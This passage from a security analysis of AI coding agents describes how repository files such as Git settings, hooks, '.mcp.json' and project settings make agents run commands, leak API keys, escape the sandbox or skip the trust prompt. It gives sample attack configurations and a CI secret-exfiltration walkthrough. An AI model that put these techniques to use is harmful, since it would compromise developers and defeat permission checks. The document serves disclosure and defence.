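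This rules out the way most developers obtain strangers' code, and makes GitSpawn considerably harder to spread than the worktree flaw. In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) objects that the remaining cases, such as a client's archive or a colleague's folder, are exactly what people give to an agent. That is true of some kinds of work, and a consultant who receives a client's project this way has little reason to be suspicious. The consultant can run `git clone --no-local` on the folder and open only the copy, which won't contain the original's Git settings but will still contain any tool configuration files that Git tracks.

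Manifold retested the agents on the day it published. Four of the eight paths still worked:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Closed as a duplicate of a same-day report | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex CLI | Published three CVE records | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
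| Cursor | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed, no advisory found |
| goose | Acknowledged | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code | Accepted | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Closed as a duplicate of a report classed as informative | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No reply after six contacts | Open in 0.21.0 |

According to paddo, vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates. Other people had evidently found the same faults independently, which suggests attackers could have too. A closed report is therefore little evidence of whether users are safe. xAI had received an earlier report on 1 July and classed it as informative, and two months later Grok Build still ran the program.

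OpenAI's three records credit three unrelated research groups and cover three different Git settings. Besides `core.fsmonitor`, an attacker could use a setting that controls where Git looks for its hooks, or one that made Git run a filter program on the project's files. OpenAI acknowledged that the program ran outside Codex's sandbox and without an approval prompt. It fixed the command-line tool in the same version that added the startup review screen for hooks, and also patched the desktop application for macOS and Windows.

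### How the fault came back in Claude Code

Anthropic had corrected the order of Claude Code's startup steps before Manifold's report. Yaniv Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how the company Sonar found the problem. Nizry logged the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust dialog appeared. One of the commands was `git status`, so a repository with the right Git setting could run a program before the user had decided whether to trust it.

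Version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, no longer ran `git status` before the user accepted the dialog. But Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the user accepted, including ones that read the user's email address and listed the files changed in the last thousand commits.

None of these obviously started a program from the repository, and Nizry's first two ideas failed. Git can pass long output to a viewer program set in the configuration, but only in a terminal, and Claude Code captured the output directly. Git can also use an external program to compare files, but the history command Claude Code ran asked only for file names. Nizry's third idea, which worked, was to use one setting to make Git check commit signatures while listing commits, and another to specify the program that checked them.

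Anthropic had fixed this by 16 December 2025 in version 2.0.71, along with a second route through Claude Code's own project settings. Nizry writes that cloning or downloading a repository was enough for an attack, but cloning alone would not have been enough for the Git route, for the same reason as in GitSpawn.

Sonar published the account on 30 April 2026. Less than two months later, Manifold found the original behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June. Neither Manifold nor Sonar identifies the release that reintroduced it. Anthropic fixed it again in version 2.1.196. According to grith, which sells a security layer for coding agents, that release came three days after Manifold's report.

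Manifold then found another path through `claude ultrareview`, a paid cloud review that Anthropic had added in version 2.1.111, after Sonar's fixes. This path used a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named, and the program again ran before the trust prompt. Anthropic had an internal ticket for it in July, but the attack still worked on 1 September.

paddo read the changelog entries for 2.0.34, for 2.1.196 and for every version after that, and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog. Most users received the fixes through automatic updates. A company that holds back updates until it has tested them had nothing in the changelog to tell it that these versions were urgent.

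Two checks after Manifold's publication suggest that the startup path has stayed closed. paddo set up an untrusted repository with a Git setting that named a script to write the time to a file, then ran Claude Code 2.1.259 there in non-interactive mode. The script didn't run, although `git status` in the same folder started it. A few days later, grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reported that versions 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 contained the text of Git options that blank out `core.fsmonitor` and disable Git's hooks.

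grith infers that Anthropic closed the cloud review path somewhere between 2.1.252 and 2.1.263. The evidence doesn't support this, because that path used a different setting from the one grith looked for. paddo left the path untested, since the review costs money and the setting is unpublished. Nor does finding the options in the program prove that Claude Code uses them for every Git command.

### Blocking settings or waiting for trust

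VS Code's 2021 fix prevents Git from running at all until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic's later fix, as paddo describes it, makes Claude Code override dangerous settings each time it calls Git. grith considers this the right fix, because blanking `core.fsmonitor` on each call stops the attack. paddo considers it fragile, because Anthropic has to remember the overrides in every new feature that calls Git, and the cloud review missed one.

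The evidence so far favours paddo. After Anthropic had dealt with the first group of settings, Nizry found a second with only a little searching, and OpenAI had to publish records for three. Cursor had the same difficulty with its list of protected files, except that here Git's developers decide how many dangerous settings there are. They regard these settings as features, and according to grith they have no plans to stop Git from applying them from a repository's configuration.

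Git's `safe.bareRepository` option doesn't solve this problem, though it is often recommended for it. Git added the option in October 2022, after Justin Steven described the abuse of `core.fsmonitor` in March of that year. It guards against a second Git repository hidden among a project's ordinary files. grith tested it on Git 2.43.0 with a repository whose own `.git` directory contained the hostile setting, and the program named in that setting ran whether the option was on or off. Blanking `core.fsmonitor` for the individual Git command did stop it.

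Waiting for trust removes the need for a complete list of settings. It can also cover programs other than Git, where care with Git's settings doesn't help. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw in which Claude Code ran Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, to check its version before showing the trust dialog. Yarn reads the project's configuration even for a version check, and that configuration can name plugins or a different copy of Yarn to run.

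Waiting to run Git commands until the user answers the trust prompt has little downside. In the meantime, the client can't show the branch name or give the model a list of changed files, but the model has no work to do yet. After the user answers, Git applies the repository's settings again, so overriding them is still worthwhile, particularly for a developer who trusts a project's code but has never looked inside its `.git` directory. The two measures work well together, and a client that only overrides the settings should also wait for the user's answer.

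The client must also determine whether a folder is trusted without relying on the repository's own files. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* describes a flaw in Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, which relied on the repository's `commondir` file to determine trust. Git uses this file to connect a worktree to the main copy of its repository. An attacker could point it to a folder the user had already trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog and immediately run the hooks in the new project's settings. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder, which is difficult when the target is a stranger but easier when the target is a colleague whose team keeps its projects in the same place.

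Vendors can use an automated test to catch such faults if they return. The test would open a repository in which every tool server, task, hook, setup file and Git setting creates its own empty file when it runs, leave the trust prompt unanswered, and fail if any of those files exists. paddo's check of Claude Code was a small version of this test, with one setting and one script. Running the test before each release would probably have caught the return of `git status` in Claude Code. It would have caught Cursor's worktree flaw only if someone had added the new setup file to the test when the feature was built.

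## Claude Code: project settings that ran commands and redirected traffic

Cloning a stranger's repository with `git clone` copies every file that Git tracks, including Claude Code's project settings in `.claude/settings.json`, but not the stranger's Git settings. In 2025 Check Point Research, which also reported MCPoison, told Anthropic about three ways to attack a developer through this file. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) published the details in *Caught in the Hook* on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three.

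### Hooks behind an unclear question

Teams use hooks when something has to happen every time, whether or not the model remembers it. A hook can run a code formatter after each edit, for example, or block changes to production files. This one creates an empty file whenever a session starts:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "SessionStart": [
      {
        "matcher": "startup",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "touch /tmp/session-started" }
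        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Donenfeld and Vanunu tested a similar hook that opened the calculator:

1. They started Claude Code in the project folder.
2. Claude Code asked whether they trusted the files in it.
3. They chose "Yes, proceed".
4. The calculator opened at once, with no further question.

The trust prompt had warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The researchers took this to mean that Claude Code would ask again before running anything, as it does before the model uses the shell. But those approval prompts cover the model's requests, whereas the client runs hooks itself. The session looked normal, so a user would have had no sign that a command had run.

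The user had already answered the startup prompt, so this was not pre-trust execution. The prompt didn't explain what a "yes" would allow, and Anthropic fixed this by rewriting it. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, describes an insufficient startup warning and lists version 1.0.87 as fixed. Check Point reported the behaviour on 21 July 2025. Anthropic finalised the fix on 26 August and published the advisory three days later, without a CVE number.

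GitLab lists a severity score of 8.8, while ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists 8.7. The difference probably comes from two versions of the CVSS scale, since Check Point's second flaw has exactly these two scores under versions 3 and 4. Both scores are high. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the wording of the prompt clearer. The hooks worked as before, and a user who accepted the new prompt was still not asked about them separately. Anthropic told Check Point that it planned to add finer controls in the following months. OpenAI later added a separate review of hooks to Codex.

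Hooks also let programs escape Claude Code's sandbox. Intruder describes a flaw (CVE-2026-25725) in the version of the sandbox that uses the Linux program bubblewrap. The sandbox made the developer's personal settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, read-only, but it left `.claude/settings.json` unprotected if that file didn't exist at startup. A malicious program in the sandbox could create the missing file with a session-start hook in it. At the next restart, Claude Code ran the hook outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights. Cursor had made much the same mistake with `.vscode/settings.json`.

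Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. Since version 2.1.314, users can also turn on an option that stops the model's editing tools from writing outside the project. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, the option also blocks these tools from changing Claude Code's settings files inside the project, because such a file could lift the restriction. Users have to edit those files themselves, as NVIDIA recommends. The option doesn't cover shell commands, so users also need a working sandbox.

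### Servers that the repository approved

By the time Donenfeld and Vanunu turned to tool servers, Anthropic had improved the trust prompt, which now mentioned that Claude Code might run commands from `.mcp.json`. The researchers thought few users would accept this in a malicious project, so they looked for a way to run a command without the user's consent.

They found two documented settings. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server in the project's `.mcp.json`, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves those it names. A team can use them to spare new members a series of questions. But Claude Code also accepted both settings from the project's own settings file, so the person who wrote a server's command could also approve it:

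1. The developer clones the repository and starts Claude Code.
2. Claude Code reads the project settings and treats the servers in `.mcp.json` as approved.
3. It runs their commands while the trust prompt is still on the screen.
4. The developer accepts or refuses, but the commands have already run.

In the demonstration, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered prompt. The researchers then replaced the calculator with a reverse shell, as they had done with the hook.

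Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 22 September and published CVE-2025-59536 on 3 October. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the first safe version and gives severity scores of 8.7 and 8.8. Since the fix, project servers don't start until the user approves them, even if the repository contains either setting.

Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), attributes the flaw to "a bug in the startup trust dialog implementation". It doesn't mention tool servers or the two settings, so a company that had to delay the update would not have learned from the advisory which files to search for. The details came out almost five months later.

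In late October 2026, the EPSS forecast in GCVE (2025) gave this flaw about a 25% chance of being exploited within 30 days. That is roughly twice the June forecast for the Copilot flaw and about 50 times those for Cursor's file-protection flaws. The forecast doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw against a real target, and it doesn't measure how many people still run a vulnerable version. Probably few do, because Claude Code normally updates itself.

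### An address that received the user's key

The third flaw involved environment variables and did not start a program. A Claude Code settings file can define these variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Companies can use such a variable to route traffic through their own server. Donenfeld and Vanunu changed `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to route the traffic through mitmproxy, a program for inspecting web requests, so that they could see what Claude Code was sending.

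The first requests arrived before anyone had answered the trust prompt. They seemed to prepare the session. They contained names of files in the repository and recent commit messages, which an attacker who owns the repository would already know. But each request also included the user's full API key, which identifies the account to Anthropic and lets anyone who has the key use the account.

An attacker could therefore put the address of their own server in the project settings and wait for someone to open the project. Encryption protects a request only in transit, so it wouldn't stop the attacker's server from reading it. The user saw an ordinary trust prompt, but even if they refused, the attacker still had the key, which would work until someone revoked it.

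The key could also expose colleagues' files. Anthropic's API groups keys into workspaces, and every key in a workspace gives access to the files stored there. The API doesn't return files that a user uploaded, but it does return files that Claude created with its code execution tool. Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to copy an uploaded file, downloaded the copy, and found it identical to the original. With a stolen key, an attacker could also delete files, fill the workspace's 100 GB of storage, or run up charges.

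NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists a score of only 5.3. The score comes from GitHub's assessment, which assumes a limited loss of confidential data and no harm to any system other than the vulnerable one. Those assumptions are hard to reconcile with the workspace demonstration, because the damage there happened in Anthropic's cloud and affected other people's files. Someone who patches only high-scoring flaws would have left this one for later.

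Check Point reported the problem on 28 October 2025 and dates the fix to 28 December. Users probably had the fix earlier, because NVD lists version 2.0.65 as fixed and, according to Nizry, the later version 2.0.71 was already available on 16 December. Anthropic published the CVE record on 21 January 2026. Claude Code now makes no API requests until the user accepts the trust prompt.

As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, that fix changes when the requests begin but still lets a project choose the address, so someone who trusts the folder might send their key to the wrong server.

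### One cause under three labels

The vulnerability databases label these flaws by the damage they cause. INCIBE classifies the early start of tool servers as code injection, and NVD classifies the leaked key as insufficiently protected credentials. A search for past cases of code injection would miss the key leak, and a security tool that monitors for unexpected programs would not have detected it either.

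Yet in both cases Claude Code made the same mistake of applying settings from a repository file while the user was still deciding whether to trust the repository. One setting made it start a program, and the other made it connect to a server. Check Point's summary describes the early execution as a transfer of authority from the user to the repository's configuration. That description also fits the redirected traffic, because the developer should decide who receives their key.

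Requiring Claude Code to ask before running any command would have stopped the servers but not the leak. Leaving the project settings unread until the user answered would have stopped both attacks. The hook flaw is a partial exception because the user did answer first, but as in the other two cases, the user had never knowingly agreed to what the settings did.

### A setting that removed the prompt

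In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed a flaw that let a repository skip the trust prompt. The `permissions.defaultMode` setting determines how much Claude Code may do without asking. Its most permissive value, `bypassPermissions`, lets Claude Code run everything without approval, which some developers want in a disposable environment.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked out the permission mode before it decided whether to show the trust prompt, and that it included the project's settings file in doing so:

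1. The developer starts Claude Code in a newly cloned project.
2. Claude Code reads the project settings and finds `bypassPermissions`.
3. It skips the trust prompt.
4. The session opens in a mode that doesn't ask before running commands.

Anthropic's documentation describes a separate warning before a session enters this mode, which users don't see again after accepting it once. If the affected versions also showed this warning, the people most exposed were those who had used the mode before, because they would have seen no prompt at all.

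As in the flaw JFrog found in Cursor's command-line agent, the project file only granted a permission, so the attacker still needed the model to run a command. But here the same setting also suppressed the prompt that might have kept the user from starting the session.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.7 and lists version 2.1.53 as the fix. It classifies the weakness as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, which would have suited the earlier flaws better than the labels they received. When a repository's file can approve its own servers or hide the prompt about that file, the security decision depends on the material the user is supposed to judge.

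### One setting at a time

Others besides Check Point also found such settings. Nizry's second route into Claude Code used `apiKeyHelper`, which names a script that supplies the user's API key. Claude Code ran this script through a shell at startup, before the trust prompt. A project could also configure a hook that ran before the prompt, months after Anthropic had rewritten the prompt to cover hooks. Unlike Nizry's Git attack, both methods worked on a project that the victim had simply cloned.

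The table lists Anthropic's changes to what a project's settings can do.

| Version | Project setting | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.87 | Hooks | Ran after an unclear trust prompt | Run after a clearer one |
| 1.0.111 | Approval of project servers | Started servers before the user answered | Servers wait for approval |
| 2.0.65 | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | Received the key before the user answered | Requests wait for trust |
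| 2.0.71 | `apiKeyHelper` and hooks | Ran before the user answered | Commands wait for trust |
| 2.1.53 | `permissions.defaultMode` | Could hide the trust prompt | Can't hide it |
| 2.1.251 | Variables for configuration and temporary folders | Took effect from project settings | Have no effect there |
| 2.1.257 | `bypassPermissions` | Took effect from project settings | Has no effect there |

Nizry recommends delaying every function that runs commands or loads dangerous settings until the user has accepted the trust prompt, and writes that Anthropic's patches now do this. The permission-mode flaw, disclosed three months after the patch Nizry describes, showed that Anthropic had delayed the known dangerous actions but Claude Code still read the project's permission mode before the prompt.

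Anthropic made the last two changes in late summer 2026, and they do more than delay when project settings take effect. After version 2.1.53, a repository could still switch off approval prompts once the user had trusted it. Version 2.1.257 ended this by ignoring `bypassPermissions` in project settings. This also protects users who trusted a project before a later commit added the setting, which a prompt on first opening can't do. Few teams lose anything, since developers can still choose the mode in their own settings.

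Version 2.1.251 stops projects from setting some less obvious variables. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates*, lists `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` and several variables for temporary folders. `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` determines where Claude Code looks for the user's configuration, so a repository that could change it might have pointed Claude Code to a folder inside the project and supplied settings that Claude Code accepts only from the user.

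The same release closed some gaps similar to Check Point's third flaw. A project can no longer turn on logging of the full contents of API requests. Claude Code also asks for approval if project settings add certain headers to those requests, such as ones that affect credentials or routing. Anthropic was still finding other ways for a project to interfere with this traffic about eight months after it fixed the redirected address.

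This is a list of exceptions, so it has the same weakness as Cursor's list of protected files. A setting in the project's files takes effect unless someone at Anthropic has recognised it as dangerous. The variables Ishikawa lists don't include `PATH`, the search path that Datadog Security Labs had changed to make Claude Code run a fake `git`. Anthropic may have dealt with `PATH` separately, but a team can't tell from a list of blocked variables whether the others are safe.

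Some of Claude Code's newer settings follow a better rule, under which a project can make a session stricter but not looser. For example, the block on reading files outside the project applies if either the user or the project turns it on, and the project can't turn off a block the user has set. If Anthropic had applied this rule to permission modes from the start, a project could never have selected `bypassPermissions`, and nobody would have had to foresee that this mode might hide the trust prompt.

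The rule doesn't settle what to do about hooks and tool servers, which add commands and so always give the repository more power. Anthropic has to either ignore them in project files, which would prevent teams from sharing them, or ask the user about them clearly. The rule also doesn't work for the base address, since no address is stricter than another. Codex accepts that setting only from the user, which seems safer.

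### Trust-prompt flaws in Anthropic's advisories

Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists 27 advisories for Claude Code up to late July 2026. Eight concern the trust prompt or code that could run before it, including two about the package manager Yarn. Most of the others concern sandbox escapes, file access or ways to bypass the approval prompts for individual commands.

One of the eight came between Check Point's first two fixes. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59041 Detail* (2025), Claude Code inserted the email address from the user's Git configuration into a command at startup. An address that contained shell syntax could run code before the user accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.105. A review limited to settings that name programs would have missed the flaw, because an email address is not meant to be run as a command.

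The newest of the eight is CVE-2026-40068, in which a forged worktree file made an unfamiliar project look like one the user already trusted. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April 2026 and gives the flaw a score of 7.7. The flaw affects versions from 2.1.63 onward, so it appeared after Anthropic fixed the permission-mode check in 2.1.53. NVD lists 2.1.84 as the fixed version. Bypassing the trust prompt was enough to run hooks, because Anthropic had decided not to ask about them separately.

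The advisories undercount the problem. Corgea's list has no title that clearly matches Nizry's `apiKeyHelper` finding, and it omits the June 2026 return of the Git fault, which Manifold reported as part of GitSpawn. Anthropic released the August and September restrictions on project settings as ordinary product changes. Other behaviour gets no advisory because Anthropic doesn't consider it a flaw. In August 2026, the researcher Kevin Breen showed that a changed `.mcp.json` could run commands in a project the user already trusted, and Anthropic replied that this was working as designed, according to the Korean news report *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026).

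## TrustFall: what a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Anthropic had already given a similar answer to Adversa AI, which published its TrustFall research on 7 May 2026. In TrustFall, the hostile entry is already in the project when the developer first opens it, whereas Breen changed a file in a project the user already trusted. Rony Utevsky, who led the research, found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI all start a repository's tool servers once the user accepts the trust prompt. All four make acceptance the default, so pressing Enter once is enough to start the servers.

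### Two files and one keypress

After Check Point's report, Anthropic stopped a project's tool servers from starting before the user answered the trust prompt, even if the repository approved them through `enableAllProjectMcpServers` or `enabledMcpjsonServers`. Adversa AI found that once the user trusted the folder, the repository's approval still took effect, so the separate server prompt never appeared.

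The attack needs two files. In this harmless version, `.mcp.json` defines a server that only creates an empty file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "linter": {
      "command": "touch",
      "args": ["/tmp/folder-was-trusted"]
    }
  }
}
```

The second file, `.claude/settings.json`, approves it:

```json
{ "enabledMcpjsonServers": ["linter"] }
```

The rest follows from one decision by the developer:

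1. The developer clones the repository and starts Claude Code in it.
2. Claude Code shows the trust prompt, with "Yes, I trust this folder" as the default.
3. The developer presses Enter.
4. Claude Code reads both files and treats `linter` as approved.
5. It runs the command with the developer's full rights.
6. The session opens as usual, with no sign that a server has started.

Adversa AI tested version 2.1.129 with a command that opened the calculator. A server named "linter" looks ordinary because linters are common tools that check code for mistakes.

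A third setting, `permissions.allow`, can lead to code execution less directly. It approves individual tool calls in advance, including calls to a tool server, and a project can set it too. The model still has to make the call, but the user then gets no approval prompt.

A repository can also put the approvals in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file meant for one developer's own settings. This file takes priority over the shared one, so Adversa AI warns Anthropic against blocking only the shared file. Anthropic has since tightened the rules for the local file. According to Anthropic's MCP documentation on `claude mcp list`, versions before 2.1.207 applied approvals from a local file that Git didn't track, even in a folder the user had never trusted. The command lists the configured servers and connects to the approved ones to check that they work. A developer who received a project as an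 archive and ran the command to inspect it could apparently have started an attacker's server.

Approvals committed to the repository take effect once the user trusts the folder. Anthropic writes that a cloned repository can't approve its own servers, but this rule applies only to untrusted folders. On its security page, Anthropic tells users that project servers "have their own approval prompt", which is true unless the project uses these settings.

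### What the four prompts told the user

The prompts differed in how much they disclosed. The table shows what Adversa AI found in May 2026, and vendors may have changed the wording since.

| Client | Mentions tool servers | Lists them | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No | Trust |
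| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Adversa AI considers Gemini CLI's prompt the most informative and recommends that the other tools list servers in theirs too. But the repository's author chooses each server's name, so a user who reads `linter` still doesn't know which command will run. VS Code's former dialog was more useful because it linked to the server's configuration entry.

Adversa AI compared the clients from Google, Cursor and GitHub only after Anthropic had responded. It then decided that it couldn't disclose a convention shared by several vendors as it would a flaw in one product. But Adversa AI also states on its research page that it reports every published finding to the affected vendor first, so it is unclear whether the other three vendors had a chance to respond before publication. In *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, Vaughan found no public response from any of them.

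Claude Code's trust prompt was better before version 2.1. It warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and offered three options: trust everything, trust the folder with its tool servers disabled, or refuse. Version 2.1 replaced it with the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a note that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here".

Losing the middle option probably matters more than losing the warning. A warning helps only people who read it and know what a tool server is, but the middle option let a developer use the agent on a stranger's code without running the stranger's servers. The remaining choice, according to Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, is to trust the folder or not use the tool at all. So someone who has just started Claude Code to look at a project will usually accept.

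The word "here" is also misleading about what is at risk, because a tool server isn't confined to the project folder. A developer thinking only of this project may believe that an empty test folder limits the damage.

### Whether Codex CLI is different

Adversa AI did not list Codex CLI among the clients it tested. Vaughan, a commentator on Codex, took its absence from the list of affected products as a sign that Codex CLI was safe and gave five reasons why, but four of them don't stop the attack.

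Codex has no setting that approves all of a project's servers at once, but in Vaughan's own diagram, they start anyway once the user trusts the folder. Codex also ignores the project's configuration until the folder is trusted, but in TrustFall the user has already trusted it. Vaughan's third reason is the sandbox, which confines the commands the model runs. This doesn't show that the sandbox also confines a tool server, which the client starts itself. The fourth is that Codex can ask before the model uses a server's tools, but the server is already running by then.

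Vaughan's fifth reason is stronger. A company can set a policy that stops Codex from loading project servers, and developers can't override it. But the policy protects only people whose employer has set one.

In Datadog Security Labs' August test, Codex started a trusted project's server before anyone had typed a message, which puts it in the same group as the other four for tool servers. In a security checklist published the same month, Vaughan (2026) tells Codex users to inspect the command of every server in an unfamiliar project and to read every hook before they first trust it. Adversa AI gives Claude Code users much the same advice.

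### Settings with stronger protection

Anthropic already stops projects from changing some settings. Adversa AI lists four that Claude Code ignored in the shared project file, including `autoMode`, which it describes as automatically approving the model's built-in tools. In May, Claude Code accepted `bypassPermissions` from a project, but only after a second prompt in red text, with "No, exit" as the default. Claude Code neither ignored the settings that approve tool servers nor showed a second prompt for them.

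Adversa AI argues that this is backwards. With `bypassPermissions`, nothing happens until the model calls a tool, whereas a tool server's command runs at startup regardless of what the model does. The repository's configuration also determines which program runs.

According to Adversa AI, Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, that the red warning is an additional layer of defence for `bypassPermissions`, and that it doesn't accept that the tool server setting lacks a boundary. There is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. In a session that never asks for approval, the model might follow instructions from a web page or a bug report, which exposes the user to people they never agreed to trust. A project's tool server starts with a command chosen by the project's contributors, whom the user has at least said they trust. This is a good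 reason for a special warning about `bypassPermissions`, but not for leaving tool servers out of the prompt.

The contrast has since become sharper, because Claude Code now ignores `bypassPermissions` in project files altogether, according to Anthropic's guide to settings files. Anthropic also protects users from much smaller problems: according to its settings reference, a cloned repository can't relabel the model menu or remap the user's keystrokes. But in a trusted folder, the same repository can still approve a program that runs with the user's full rights.

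### Automated builds with nobody to ask

Many teams run Claude Code in automated jobs, for example to review each pull request. Anthropic publishes an official GitHub Action for this, a ready-made component that a team adds to its workflow. There is no terminal in such a job, so Claude Code can't show a trust prompt. In May 2026 the action also enabled the project's tool servers by default, so an attacker didn't need the second file:

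1. An outside contributor opens a pull request that adds a `.mcp.json`.
2. The team's workflow downloads that branch and starts Claude Code through the action.
3. Claude Code starts the server without asking anyone.
4. The server's command reads the job's environment variables, which may include deployment keys and access tokens.

Adversa AI tried this on its own repository with a made-up secret among the variables. A few seconds after the workflow started, the secret and all the other variables arrived at a web address the researchers controlled.

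The test shows that the attack works, but not how many projects are vulnerable. When an outsider opens a pull request from their own copy of a repository, GitHub normally withholds the repository's stored secrets from the jobs this triggers. The most exposed teams are probably those that have changed their workflow to give such jobs access to secrets, and those where an attacker can already push a branch to the main repository. In SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, Adversa AI co-founder Alex Polyakov said that the developers of widely used tools were a realistic target. An attacker who obtained the keys for publishing such a tool could send malicious code to everyone who installs it.

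Anthropic still documented this behaviour in November 2026, but Claude Code could instead leave the servers off when there is no prompt. According to the June version of Anthropic's security page, non-interactive runs skipped the trust check unless the user asked for a separate worktree, which required someone to have already trusted the folder. When it runs non-interactively in an untrusted folder, Claude Code also ignores the project's list of plugin marketplaces, which are catalogues of add-ons, even though it starts the project's tool servers.

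Refusal would be the safer default for both. A job often runs on a new machine where nobody has trusted anything, so a team that wants tool servers would have to name them in the job's setup. Claude Code's `--strict-mcp-config` option already does nearly this. It loads the servers that the person starting Claude Code has specified and ignores those in `.mcp.json`. A team can turn this on now, but the teams most at risk don't know they need to.

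Adversa AI recommends running Claude Code only on branches that someone has already reviewed. That stops strangers' pull requests from reaching it, but it also prevents a team from using the agent to review them. A team that wants those reviews can keep production secrets out of the job and add a check that fails whenever a pull request changes `.mcp.json`. The check has to finish before Claude Code starts, or the server defined in that file will already have run.

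### Consent to the folder and consent to its programs

Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Adversa AI sets out Anthropic's reasoning in an appendix. Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts it consents to the whole configuration, including `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`. In Anthropic's view, the flaw Check Point had found violated this boundary because the server started before the user answered the prompt, whereas a server that starts after the user accepts is behaving as designed.

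Anthropic didn't respond to Help Net Security's request for comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. Anthropic's documentation is consistent with the position Adversa AI describes.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where its boundary lies, but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Users see a question about whether they trust a project, but no mention that programs will start immediately and can read files outside it. Adversa AI argues that a reasonable person would think the question is about the code in the folder, and wouldn't expect a "yes" to run a command that can read their login keys.

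Much of the dispute is about definitions. Both sides agree that the project's settings cause the command to run after the user accepts. Whether to call this a vulnerability depends on what Anthropic promises, and Adversa AI leaves that decision to Anthropic.

The factual disagreement is about what users understand when they press Enter. Anthropic's argument works only if people who accept the prompt have a fair idea of what it allows. Adversa AI is certain that they don't, but its report includes no test with users. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing developers the old and new prompts and asking which programs would start if they accepted. Until someone does, it is hard to say how much the change in wording matters, since many people may not have read the old warning either.

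Anthropic's decisions give some support to Adversa AI. By the reasoning Anthropic used in 2026, a user affected by the hook flaw Check Point reported had consented by accepting the trust prompt. Yet in 2025 Anthropic treated the prompt's unclear wording as a flaw and rewrote it, so it evidently believed then that a user could accept a prompt without giving meaningful consent. Its decision a few versions later to replace a specific warning with a general one is difficult to reconcile with that belief.

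Anthropic does not treat trust in a folder as consent to everything in its configuration. Besides ignoring `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code omits the user's Anthropic key and similar credentials if a project's `.mcp.json` includes them in a remote server's address or headers. Anthropic says this prevents the project from sending them to a server it names. So Anthropic already expects that a user might accept the prompt for a project that tries to steal their credentials. A local server defined in the same file is at least as dangerous, because it can search the whole home directory for other keys.

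Anthropic's position is least convincing for automated jobs. Whoever set up the workflow agreed to run an agent on future pull requests, but may never have seen a trust prompt or known that a stranger's pull request could include a program for the agent to start. That would weaken any argument from Anthropic that this person consented in advance.

### What would restore the choice

Adversa AI asks Anthropic to make three changes to Claude Code. It would ignore settings that approve servers and tool calls when they come from any file inside the project. It would show a separate prompt for tool servers, with refusal as the default. And it would ask the user to approve each new server once, by name.

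The first change would do the most for the least effort, because Claude Code would then use its existing approval prompt. However, new team members would have to answer prompts that the project's settings now let them skip. The third change should be corrected so that Claude Code stores the exact command the user approved, because approval by name alone would allow the same swap as in MCPoison.

Until Anthropic makes such changes, Adversa AI advises companies to use managed settings, which an administrator installs. A developer can also create the managed settings file on their own machine. Utevsky told Help Net Security that no other settings can override these, while Polyakov said Adversa AI rarely sees anyone use them securely.

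Part of the recommended configuration may not work, however. Adversa AI suggests setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to `false` and `enabledMcpjsonServers` to an empty list. The first setting should work, because a managed value replaces the project's value. But according to Anthropic's guide to settings files, Claude Code combines lists from different files, except for certain model settings. An empty managed list would then leave the project's list intact, and a repository could still approve `linter` by name, as in the example above.

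A company that doesn't need project servers can use a stricter managed setting, `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`. When an administrator applies it to tool servers, Claude Code stops loading them from `.mcp.json`, even if the repository has approved them, and from the developer's own `~/.claude.json`. The company then has to supply the servers its developers need another way, such as through managed settings or an approved plugin.

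## Install links and approval windows that showed something other than what would happen

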